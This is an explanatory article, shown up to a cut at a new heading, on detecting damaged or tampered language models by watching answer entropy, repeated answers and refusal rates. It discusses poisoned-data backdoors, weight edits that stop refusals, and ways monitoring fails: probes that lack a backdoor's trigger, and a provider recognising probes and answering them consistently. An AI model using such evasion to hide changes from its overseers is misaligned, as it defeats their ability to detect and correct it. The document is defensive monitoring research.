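# Answer entropy, repeated answers and refusal rates as early warning of damaged or tampered language models

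## Background: the statistics and the kinds of damage

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The usual check on its quality is a task metric, a score such as accuracy on a set of exam questions, which requires correct answers to compute. The model's weights (the billions of numbers learned in training), the software around them or the chips underneath can change while the answers stay fluent and the score stays the same. Silent corruption is an unintended or unauthorised change to a model or its serving system that raises no error and leaves outputs looking normal.

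Some statistics of a model's outputs are easy to collect and don't require correct answers: how much its answers to one question vary, how often it repeats an answer, and how often it refuses. If these change before accuracy falls, they could serve as an early warning. Whether they do depends on what each one measures and on what has gone wrong.

### How a model turns probabilities into text

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary of possible tokens is fixed and usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The model uses the text so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A decoder then uses a pseudo-random number generator to draw one token, appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Hydari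 and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different 20-token continuations. One different draw near the start can lead to a quite different answer.

The caller can often set a temperature *T*, which rescales the logits *z* before the softmax:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At temperature *T* = 1, the decoder samples from the distribution that the model learned. As *T* approaches 0, nearly all the probability goes to the top token and the choice becomes deterministic, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains. Above 1, the distribution flattens. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at *T* = 1 have probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at *T* = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at *T* = 2. Repeated answers would become more common at *T* = 0.5 and rarer at *T* = 2, even though the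 model's weights are unchanged. Anyone who tracks repetition therefore has to hold the temperature fixed, along with settings such as top-p, which cuts off the unlikely tail of the distribution before sampling.

Some providers no longer let users choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 reject any temperature other than the default. Testers can still ask these models the same question many times, but with only the variety that the default temperature gives.

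A log probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives a token. A probability of 0.6 has a logprob of about −0.51. A model's operator can read all the logprobs, but outsiders get a few at best. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option to return logprobs for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, but support varies by model. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an error message that "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which are models that write out intermediate working before they answer. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried the endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Each endpoint is one model served by one provider through a programming interface. Of the 710 endpoints that responded,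 164 (23 per cent) returned logprobs.

Logprobs also vary when the same request is repeated. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks, and the logprobs fluctuated around an average. The other requests in the same batch and the machine that handles the request both slightly alter the arithmetic. Different readings from an unaltered model are normal, so a check for change has to compare distributions of readings.

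### The kinds of silent corruption

It helps to sort the damage by cause.

1. Faulty hardware. Engineers use the narrower term silent data corruption when a processor gives a wrong result with no hardware indication, which is the definition in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of data-centre graphics chips. Some faults are transient: *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) follows unexpected bit flips as they spread through the computation of an answer. Others are permanent defects, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) points out that a permanent defect may still act only intermittently, depending on operating conditions.
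2. Undisclosed compression or substitution. To save money, a provider may store the weights at lower numerical precision (quantisation), delete some of them (pruning), or serve a cheaper model under the same name.
3. A bad software or prompt change. Examples are a wrongly implemented decoding setting and an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts before every conversation. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the platform X got a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.
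4. Training that degrades. A hardware fault during training can show up much later, as a sudden jump in the training error, or it can stay hidden while the quality of the final model falls, as *TrainSDC* (2026) describes. Repeated training on model-written text does damage of another sort: it strips out rare outputs, a finding that Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite from earlier work.
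5. Poisoned data. Someone plants examples in the training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not want. Often the aim is a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.
6. Deliberate weight changes. A person with access to the weights trains them a little further on new examples (fine-tuning) or edits them directly, for instance to stop the model refusing.

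The causes overlap. Poisoned data ends up as altered weights, and an insider can be behind almost any of the six. For someone watching the outputs, the cause matters less than whether the change is gradual or sudden and whether it affects every answer or only a few.

### Four statistics and a worked example

Suppose someone asks a model the same question *n* times and sorts the final answers into groups, with *n*ᵢ answers in group *i*. The true probability that an answer falls in group *i* is *p*ᵢ.

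Answer entropy is the Shannon entropy of the final answers:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Answer entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer, and ln *k* if it gives *k* answers equally often. Natural logarithms give the entropy in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. The usual estimate, the plug-in estimate, replaces the unknown probabilities *p*ᵢ with the observed shares *n*ᵢ/*n*.

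Token entropy applies the same formula to the model's probabilities *q*(*v*) for the next token *v*:

$$H_{\text{token}}=-\sum_{v} q(v)\ln q(v)$$

Calculating token entropy requires the model's next-token probabilities, and a service that returns only the top 20 allows only an approximation. Token entropy also measures something different from answer entropy. If a model words its reply in a dozen ways but answers "Paris" every time, token entropy is high within the replies and answer entropy is zero.

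The collision rate is the share of pairs of sampled answers that are identical. It estimates the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers match:

$$C=\sum_i p_i^2, \qquad \hat{C}=\frac{\sum_i n_i(n_i-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Busa-Fekete and Syed (2025) note in *Near-optimal algorithms for private estimation and sequential testing of collision probability* that each field that rediscovers collision probability (*C*) gives it a new name. Ecologists call it the Simpson index, and economists call it the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Its reciprocal, 1/*C*, is an effective number of answers, meaning the number of equally likely answers that would have the same collision probability.

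The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer, *r*/*N* for *r* refusals among *N* prompts. OpenAI's response format has a separate field for refusals, and Anthropic's gives a stop reason and a category. If a service doesn't label refusals, someone has to classify the text, with some error. Even with labels, counting unanswered prompts can miss refusals, because Anthropic offers to pass refused requests to another model automatically.

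Now take ten answers to one question, split 6, 3 and 1. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the plug-in answer entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90 \text{ nats}\approx 1.30 \text{ bits}.$$

Suppose ten answers fall into matching groups of six, three and one. Ten answers make 45 pairs. The group of six contains 15 matching pairs, the group of three contains 3, and the single answer contains none, so the collision rate is 18/45 = 0.40 and the effective number of answers is its reciprocal, 2.5.

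Neither figure depends on whether the six answers are right or wrong. Answer entropy is a poor guide to correctness on a single question. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, sampled five answers at each reasoning step on 300 school mathematics problems, using a small open model that got 63 per cent of them right. Ranking the problems by the entropy at the last step and keeping the best three-quarters raised accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points. Using these statistics as an alarm is a more modest proposal, because a shift in them would show that the model has changed but not whether it got worse.

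Work by Skobelev and colleagues gives reason to doubt that damaged models generally repeat themselves more. Before any further training, three of the four models they studied gave colliding answers to survey questions a median of 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as human respondents did. On programming tasks, where they measured how similar the solutions were, the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level. They also prove that fitting a model to limited data can either raise or lower diversity. They studied ordinary fine-tuning, so the result applies to damage only by analogy, but it makes an alarm that watches only for a rise in repetition look risky.

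Answer entropy and the collision rate both need answers that can repeat. Paragraph-length replies almost never match word for word, so all ten fall into separate groups. The collision rate is then 0 and the plug-in entropy is at its maximum of ln 10, whatever the model's condition. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) makes the same objection to counting exact matches among long completions. *Beyond Parallel Blindness* (2026) applies the collision estimate to text from language models and has to use an arbitrary convention for the effective number when no pair collides. The remedies are to ask questions with short answers, to extract the final number or letter from a longer reply, as Zhao did, or to replace exact matching with a text-similarity score.

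### Why small samples make entropy look too low

The plug-in entropy of a single answer is always zero. With two answers, it is zero if they match and ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats if they differ. If three possible answers have true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.90 nats. Two sampled answers then differ 54 per cent of the time, so the estimate averages 0.37 nats. With ten samples it averages 0.78, which is still too low. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain the general reason in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*. The observed shares equal the true probabilities on average, but entropy is a concave function of them, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a concave function lies below its value at the average.

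The oldest repair is the Miller–Madow correction. *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) writes it with *m*, the number of distinct answers actually observed:

$$\hat{H}_{MM}=\hat{H}+\frac{m-1}{2n}$$

For the ten answers above, the correction adds (3 − 1)/20 = 0.1 nats and brings the estimate from 0.90 to 1.00. The correction is only partial, because if the rarest answer has a true probability of 0.1, ten draws miss it about 35 per cent of the time, and *m* is then too small. Over many samples of ten, the corrected estimate averages 0.87, which is closer to 0.90 but still below it. More elaborate estimators exist, and the choice between them can change results a great deal. When Arora and colleagues reran an earlier study of how adjectives go with gendered nouns, a better estimator nearly halved the reported effect in all the languages they tested.

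In monitoring, the bias does the most harm when the baseline and later checks use different sample sizes. In this example, a team that records a baseline with 50 answers per question and then checks each week with ten will see estimated entropy fall by about 0.09 nats, even if nothing is wrong with the model. Using the same sample size for both removes most of the problem.

*Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (2026) shows that the pair-counting estimate of the collision rate is unbiased, so it is right on average even for small samples. Squaring the observed shares and adding them up instead gives 0.46 for the ten answers, which is too high because it counts every answer as matching itself. Busa-Fekete and Syed note that the number of samples needed to estimate Shannon entropy grows almost in proportion to the number of possible answers, while the number needed for collision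 probability does not depend on how many answers are possible. On statistical grounds, counting repeats works better when samples are few.

### Probe sets and live traffic

A monitor can compute these statistics on live traffic or on a probe set, a fixed list of prompts sent repeatedly. Live traffic requires no extra prompts and covers what people really ask, but the statistics can shift because users change what they send. Suppose that 2 per cent of requests are dangerous, and that the model refuses 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. Its overall refusal rate is 2.8 per cent. If the dangerous share doubles after a news story, the rate rises to 4.6 per cent even though the model hasn't changed.

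A probe set rules out a change in prompts as the explanation. As Gao and colleagues put it, both samples draw their prompts from the same distribution, so any difference must lie in the answers given the prompts. This holds only if the whole input stays fixed, including anything beyond the visible request. Hydari and Iqbal list retrieved documents, stored memory and available tools among the things that can change the input while the visible request looks identical.

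A probe set can't reveal a backdoor unless one of the probes contains its trigger. A provider could also hide tampering by learning to recognise the probes and answering them consistently. Chauvin and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but add that it would risk visible inconsistencies elsewhere.

### Two meanings of "early"

When training goes wrong gradually, the lead time of a warning is the interval between the alarm and the visible drop in performance. If an output statistic crosses its alarm level on Monday and the benchmark visibly drops on Thursday, the lead time is three days. Gao and colleagues came close to measuring this when they compared texts sampled from successive copies of a model during fine-tuning with texts from the original. Their test already detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the data, or 42 training steps. Calculating a lead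 time would also require the task metric at the same points.

Many kinds of corruption happen with no such lead-up. When a provider swaps in a compressed model, entropy and accuracy change at the same moment. It is then more useful to compare how small a change each check can detect for the same money. Chauvin and colleagues estimated the cost of a year of hourly checks on one model at GPT-4.1 rates: $332 for a benchmark of 100 algebra questions, $146 for a comparison of sampled texts, and 14 cents for the logprobs of a single token. They also deleted growing fractions of models' weights to find where each check became reliable. The logprob test became reliable when about one weight in a thousand or fewer was deleted, the benchmark at one in sixteen, and the text comparison only at one in two. The text comparison needs no correct answers but was less sensitive than the accuracy benchmark,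 so doing without labels does not by itself make a check more sensitive.

The cost of a test limits how often a team can run it, which delays detection. A team that can afford to run a benchmark only once a month will detect a sudden model swap two weeks late on average, however sensitive the benchmark is, while an hourly probe can detect it the same day. Even small costs can be prohibitive. DailyBench, a public project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost five dollars a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

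### Power, false-alarm rate and AUC

Each of these alarms compares a statistic with a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the test reports a change when there is none, and power is the chance that it detects a real change. To set the threshold, a tester compares the unaltered model with itself many times and picks a level that the statistic exceeds in only a small share of those comparisons, often 5 per cent. The tester then estimates power by repeatedly comparing the model with a deliberately altered copy. Power depends on the particular change and the number of samples, so a figure such as "77 per cent power" means little without both.

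A lower threshold detects more changes but also raises more false alarms. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen comparison of the original model with an altered one scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison of the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

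AUC is convenient for ranking methods, but it can make them look better than they are in use. Suppose a probe set has 100 questions with ten answers to each, and the true split on every question is 60, 30 and 10 per cent. The collision estimate for one question has a standard deviation of about 0.13, so a single question gives very little information. The standard deviation falls to 0.013 for the average over 100 questions, and is about 0.018 for the difference between two such runs. If a change raises the true collision rate from 0.46 to 0.50, and the noise is normal and equally large before and after, the AUC is 0.94. The test then catches the change 70 per cent of the time at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, but only 18 per cent of the time at a rate of one false alarm in a thousand tests.

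## Theory: when outputs can change before accuracy does

An early warning is possible only if a model's answers can change while its accuracy stays the same. Probability theory guarantees that the full distribution of answers changes at least as much as accuracy does, but the same is not guaranteed for entropy, the collision rate or other single numbers computed from that distribution.

### Accuracy can't move further than the answers do

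Let *P* be the distribution of a model's answers to one question before a change, and *Q* the distribution afterwards. The total variation between them is half the summed absolute difference:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_a |P(a)-Q(a)|$$

For any set of answers *A*, the probability of landing in *A* can't change by more than this amount, a standard fact that *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) lists among its preliminaries:

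$$|P(A)-Q(A)|\le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Both distributions sum to one, so the total probability gained by some answers equals the total lost by others, and this amount is the total variation. No set of answers can gain or lose more than that. If *A* is the set of correct answers, *P*(*A*) is the accuracy on that question, so accuracy can't change by more than the total variation. The bound still holds when both quantities are averaged over questions, and it applies to refusal rates too, since refusals are also a set of answers.

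Accuracy changes by the full total variation only if all the probability that moves goes from right answers to wrong ones, or all of it goes the other way. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, one wrong answer 30 per cent and another wrong answer 10 per cent. If a change to the model makes the two wrong answers equally likely, at 20 per cent each, the total variation is 0.1 but accuracy stays the same. Answer entropy rises from 0.90 to 0.95 nats, and the collision rate falls from 0.46 to 0.44. Both measures can therefore give early warning of a change that accuracy misses, though it would take many questions to distinguish a 0.02 shift in the collision rate from noise.

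Many benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so their scores can stay the same while the token probabilities change. If the correct token has probability 0.7 and the next most likely has 0.2, the answer stays correct until another token becomes more likely. Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the top token can't change unless the total variation between the original and changed next-token distributions is at least half the gap between the top two probabilities, which is 0.25 in this example. This is because the probability lost by the old top token and the probability gained by the new one must add up to at least the gap, and neither can exceed the total variation. When the gaps are wide, the probabilities can change a lot before a greedy benchmark's score falls.

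When the gap between the two most likely answers is narrow, greedy accuracy can change even though the sampled answers barely do. Suppose the right answer has probability 0.501 and a wrong one has 0.499. A total variation of 0.001 is enough to make them equal, and any further shift towards the wrong answer makes greedy decoding choose it. This doesn't violate the accuracy bound, which compares accuracy and answers at the same temperature. Greedy decoding puts all the probability on one answer, so the distribution of greedy answers has changed completely too.

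*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) puts a formula on this for reward models, which score candidate answers and pick the better of two. If *m* is the original margin between the two scores, and compressing the model adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation *σ*, then

$$P(\text{flip}\mid m)=\Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tied comparison flips half the time. At a margin of one noise unit the chance is 16 per cent, and at two it is 2.3 per cent. In the paper's own measurements, at least 89 per cent of flips fell within two units. A benchmark full of questions that a model answers with a wide margin will therefore hold steady under light damage, and that steadiness is poor evidence that nothing happened.

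### Why entropy can miss a large change

Now suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the change lowers the model's chance of answering correctly from 60 to 40 per cent. Accuracy falls by 20 points, which equals the total variation distance between the old and new answer distributions. Entropy stays at 0.97 bits, and the collision rate stays at 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

Neither answer entropy nor the collision rate depends on which answer has which probability. Mathematicians call such quantities symmetric because shuffling the labels doesn't change them. *The Broad Optimality of Profile Maximum Likelihood* (2019) gives Shannon entropy and the wider family of Rényi entropies as examples. The collision rate is also symmetric, because its negative logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order two.

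The worst case is a model that always answered "Paris" and now always answers "Lyon". Accuracy on that question drops from 100 per cent to zero, while entropy stays at zero and the collision rate stays at one. Sebastian Farquhar, who helped develop a method that measures entropy over the meanings of answers, acknowledged the same limit in detecting errors in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

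Short of an outright swap, how strongly the collision rate responds depends on where the model starts. With two possible answers at probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*,

$$C=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad \frac{dC}{dp}=2(2p-1).$$

If the model goes from giving its usual answer 100 per cent of the time to 95 per cent, the collision rate falls from 1 to 0.905, nearly twice as far as accuracy would. If it goes from 50 to 45 per cent, the collision rate only moves from 0.5 to 0.505. Entropy also barely changes near 50 per cent. So at ordinary temperatures, counting repeated answers is most sensitive on questions that the model nearly always answers the same way.

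The remedy for swapped answers is to keep the old answers, not just their entropy. Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, count matches within each of two samples and also matches between them. If the distributions are the same, all three match rates should agree. If not, the shortfall estimates the squared distance:

$$\sum_a (P(a)-Q(a))^2=\sum_a P(a)^2+\sum_a Q(a)^2-2\sum_a P(a)Q(a)$$

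For the swap from 60/40 to 40/60, both collision rates are 0.52 and the match rate between old and new answers is 0.48. The squared distance is 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08, whereas an unaltered model would give zero. This calculation doesn't require knowing which answer is right. One of the tests that Gao and colleagues tried makes the same comparison on whole completions, but long texts hardly ever match, which is a problem for the test.

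Squared distance has its own weakness when there are many possible answers. Suppose the old model spreads its replies evenly over 100 answers and the new model spreads its replies evenly over 100 different ones. Total variation is 1, yet the squared distance is only 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, a quarter of what the 60/40 swap produced. Batu and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to test for squared distance doesn't depend on how many answers are possible. For total variation, the number needed grows roughly as the number of possible answers to the power two-thirds, so a thousand times as many possible answers requires about a hundred times as many samples. This is another reason to write probes that have short answers.

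Small readings also need care, because some measures shrink faster than the shift itself. A swap from 51/49 to 49/51 has a tenth of the total variation of a swap from 60/40 to 40/60, but a hundredth of the squared distance. Felicio notes that Kullback–Leibler divergence, which most reports on compressed models use, behaves like squared distance. It grows with the square of a small shift, while total variation and the gaps between tokens grow in proportion to the shift. Total variation is much more directly related to changed answers. Across the altered models that Felicio tested, the median was 1.05 changed top tokens per unit of total variation.

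### Gains and losses that cancel

Accuracy can also miss a change because it averages over questions. Suppose a model gets each of two questions right 60 per cent of the time and has only one wrong answer to each. After a change, it gets one right 80 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent. Mean accuracy is still 60 per cent, although the total variation distance between the old and new answer distributions is 0.2 on each question. Average entropy does change in this example, falling from 0.97 to 0.85 bits, and the average collision rate rises from 0.52 to 0.60.

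Entropy and the collision rate change in this example only because of the numbers chosen. If accuracy had gone from 40 to 60 per cent on one question and from 60 to 40 on the other, average accuracy, entropy and collision rate would all have stayed the same. Changes in entropy can cancel across questions just as changes in accuracy can. It is safer to measure the distance between old and new answers on each question and then average the distances, which can't cancel because they are never negative.

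Cancellation on this scale happens in practice. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) describes compressed models that each made between 83 and 769 decisions worse, while the net change ranged from 1 to 297. But a large change in the answers doesn't necessarily mean hidden harm. On one small model, Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights that changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. Total variation puts an upper limit on the damage but doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell.

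### How much of a change stands out from the noise

The analysis so far assumes that the probabilities are known exactly. In practice, a tester estimates them from samples, so a statistic that changes less can still give better warning if it is also less noisy.

Take a model that gets 70 per cent of 1,000 questions right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a score *s* on *n* questions as

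$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{1000}}\approx 1.45\text{ points}.$$

For two independent runs, each with its own questions, the variances add, so the difference has a standard error of √2 × 1.45 ≈ 2.05 points. A two-point fall is about one standard error, so an unaltered model would show a fall at least that large roughly one time in six.

Compare a refusal rate that rises from 2 to 4 per cent on 1,000 prompts. The change is again two points, but *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.0196 at 2 per cent and 0.0384 at 4 per cent, against 0.21 for the accuracy score. The standard error of the difference is

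$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0196+0.0384}{1000}}\approx 0.76\text{ points},$$

and the rise is about 2.6 standard errors. Accuracy would have to fall by about 5.5 points to stand out as clearly.

The refusal rate has this advantage only because refusals are rare. A rise from 30 to 32 per cent would be as hard to detect as the fall in accuracy. The refusal rate is also useful only if the damage affects refusals.

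The accuracy figure is also noisier than it needs to be, because it assumes new questions for each run. Using the same questions for both runs removes the noise caused by some question sets being harder than others. In Miller's formula for this paired comparison, the variance falls by twice the covariance between the two sets of scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares many pairs of models and finds that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one score. By this rule of thumb, the 2.05 points fall to about 1.45.

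The rule comes from splitting the variance of a single score into a part due to which questions came up and a part due to which answers the model sampled. Wang assumes that question difficulty follows a beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p* for a language model with accuracy *p*, which makes the two parts equal. When an unaltered model takes the same test twice, question difficulty cancels out of the difference between the two scores, leaving only the answer noise from both runs. Each run's noise contributes half the variance of a single score, so the difference has the same variance as one score.

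Asking each question several times reduces the answer noise further. With ten answers per question, the standard error in this example falls from 1.45 to about 0.46 points, so a two-point fall is more than four standard errors, but this takes ten times as many queries. Wang gives a similar calculation for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models with about 50 per cent accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant on separate questions with one answer each. On the same questions, with enough repeated answers, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

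Wang objects to evaluations that count only answer noise, since a good score on one set of questions may not carry over to another. This objection matters less for monitoring, because different answers to the same questions are enough to show that something has changed. The choice of questions matters only for the further claim that the model has become worse in general. Fixed prompts also help when measuring the refusal rate, especially if the model refuses the same prompts every time.

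Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove answer noise, partly because it changes the behaviour under test. Suppose a model has a 70 per cent chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0 it always answers correctly. If damage then cuts the 70 per cent to 55, the model still always answers correctly at *T* = 0, so a test at that temperature doesn't show the 15-point fall.

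### Border inputs

When a prompt's two most likely first tokens are tied, low temperature instead makes changes to the model easier to detect. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call such prompts border inputs and prove that their sensitivity to change grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. The method needs only the first token of each reply, not logprobs.

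Their argument starts with the best test anyone could run. A tester sends one prompt *n* times, and the model's weights have moved a small distance in some direction. The distance is *s*/√*n*, so it shrinks as the queries multiply; a fixed change would become trivial to detect with enough of them. For a false-alarm rate *α*, the chance that the best test misses the change approaches

$$\Phi\left(z_\alpha-s\cdot \mathrm{SNR}\right),$$

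where *z*ₐ is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Everything about the prompt and the temperature enters through the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR. If *s* · SNR is 1.645, the test detects half of such changes, and at twice that value it detects 95 per cent.

The next step works out this ratio for a language model. A small change in the weights shifts the logit of each token *i* by some amount *u*ᵢ per unit of change. The ratio turns out to be the variance of those shifts, with each token weighted by its probability at temperature *T*, divided by *T*²:

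$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{1}{T^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p}(u)$$

If only two tokens are in contention, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, this equals *p*(1 − *p*)*d*²/*T*², where *d* is the difference between their shifts. Lowering the temperature amplifies the signal through the division by *T*², but it also makes the probabilities more lopsided, which shrinks *p*(1 − *p*).

If one token leads by a logit gap of Δ, each rival's probability is at most e^(−Δ/*T*). That shrinks exponentially as *T* falls, much faster than 1/*T*² grows, and the ratio goes to zero. If two tokens are exactly tied, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at one quarter however low the temperature, nothing offsets the division by *T*², and the ratio goes to infinity. These are the values of SNR² for two tokens with *d* = 1:

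| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 20 | 0.0045 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 42 | 0.0000008 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 | effectively 0 |

The number of queries required is inversely proportional to SNR², so a tied prompt needs a hundredth as many queries at *T* = 0.1 as at *T* = 1. A near-tie works nearly as well until the temperature drops far below the gap. At *T* = 1 a tie has hardly any advantage over a clear leader, so border inputs help little on a service that rejects low temperatures.

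Suppose a change to the model raises one of two tied logits by 0.01. At *T* = 1, the split goes from 50/50 to about 50.2/49.8, which nobody would notice. At *T* = 0.001, dividing by the temperature turns the same shift into ten units, and the favoured token appears more than 99.99 per cent of the time. Entropy falls from one bit to almost zero, and the collision rate doubles from 0.5 to nearly 1. At ordinary temperatures, a 50/50 question was the worst place to count repeats because small shifts barely change the repeat rate. Near zero temperature, a small shift in the logits can produce a large shift in the answers to the same question.

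The theorem does not apply to changes that move all the tied logits by the same amount, because these leave the tie intact. Chauvin and colleagues show that almost no direction of change does this, so an accidental fault is very unlikely to preserve the tie. The result covers small changes and assumes that repeated answers are independent.

Exact ties between logits occur because computers round numbers; without rounding, they should almost never happen. Felicio notes that logits in a common 16-bit format can only take values spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, and found exact ties for first place at a median of 1.16 per cent of positions in greedily decoded text. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they see to rounding and to small run-to-run variations in a server's arithmetic. They also find that many services behave differently at a temperature of exactly zero than the limit as temperature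 approaches zero would predict, perhaps because the software treats zero as a special case.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. Three tries use the fewest queries per border input found, unless over three-quarters of the candidates are ties. If a prompt is split 50/50 between two tokens, both appear 50 per cent of the time in two tries and 75 per cent of the time in three. The tester then records a longer baseline for the prompts that remain. In its simplest form, the later check raises an alarm if a token appears in the baseline but not the new sample, or the reverse. This catches a change from a tie between two tokens to a tie between one of them and a third, which entropy can't detect.

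With so few draws, false alarms are a problem because an unaltered model gives the same answer in all three new draws a quarter of the time on a 50/50 prompt. In their experiments, the researchers instead averaged the total variation over five prompts, which gave an AUC of 0.87 even for a model altered by a single step of fine-tuning.

This sensitivity has little to do with accuracy, because the prompts are meaningless strings with no right answer and a harmless update can break a tie as easily as a harmful one. An alarm from border inputs is therefore a reason to run the benchmark, which is still needed to measure accuracy.

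### Changes that never reach the sampled outputs

Every method so far depends on some difference in the outputs that the tester collects. Suppose someone picks the old or the new model by tossing a coin and hands the tester one answer from it. As *The matrix-vector complexity of $Ax=b$* (2026) states in a review of standard results, no procedure can guess which model it came from with a success rate above

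$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\right).$$

For the swap from 60/40 to 40/60, the best possible guess from a single answer is right 60 per cent of the time. More answers raise this limit, because the total variation between whole batches of answers is larger than between single answers. With ten answers, the limit is about 73 per cent.

If the altered model behaves differently only on inputs that the tester never sends, the total variation between the two models' sampled outputs is zero, however many answers the tester collects. The best possible guess about which model produced them is then right 50 per cent of the time. By the data processing inequality, no statistic calculated from the answers can increase the total variation. Any alarm based on them therefore goes off equally often on both models, so its power equals its false-alarm rate.

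A fixed probe set that lacks a backdoor's trigger is always in this position. Sampling live traffic may catch the trigger, but the chance is often small. If one request in a million contains it, a sample of 10,000 requests has a 1 per cent chance of including it, and a 95 per cent chance requires about three million requests. Even then, the tester has to notice a single odd answer among all the others.

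Retraining is hard to confine like this. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code, their test detected the change even in the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages. Changes outside the weights are easier to confine. For example, a rule in the serving software that sends only requests containing a certain phrase to another model leaves the distribution of answers to all other requests unchanged.

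## Drift detection without correct answers

An alarm based on output statistics can show that a model has changed, but not whether its answers have got worse. Engineers who run image classifiers have a similar problem, because new photographs constantly arrive without labels. They have found ways to estimate accuracy from a classifier's outputs alone, and researchers have since tried this on language models. The method often works when an unaltered model is given unfamiliar inputs. In silent corruption, however, the model changes while the inputs may stay the same, and in the closest tests of this situation some estimates were wrong by more than 50 percentage points.

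### Detecting a shift in the data

A classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes and gives every class a probability, much as a language model does for each possible next token. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured how many unlabelled images it takes to notice that the incoming data have changed. They trained classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They altered the test sets, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing images of one class, and compared the classifiers' outputs on the altered and ordinary sets.

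The simplest method compared how often the classifier predicted each class. At a significance level of 5 per cent, it detected 22 per cent of the shifts with 100 images and 46 per cent with 1,000. Comparing the predicted probabilities instead raised these figures to 47 and 70 per cent, which was also better than comparing the raw pixels. Even with 10,000 images, though, comparing probabilities detected mild noise only 10 per cent of the time. Chauvin and colleagues likewise found that logprobs from language models revealed much smaller changes than sampled text did.

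A two-sample test works the same way whether the inputs or the model changed, so this method also applies to silent corruption. Its main weakness is that it detects harmless changes too. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects seen from one side and tested it on the same objects seen from the other. The test detected the difference, but the classifier stayed accurate. The test also detected a harmless shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

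To find out whether a shift matters, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling only the new images that look least like the old ones and checking the classifier on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling 0.1% to 1% of the images. After an alarm, an operator could similarly check a few dozen of the answers that changed most.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

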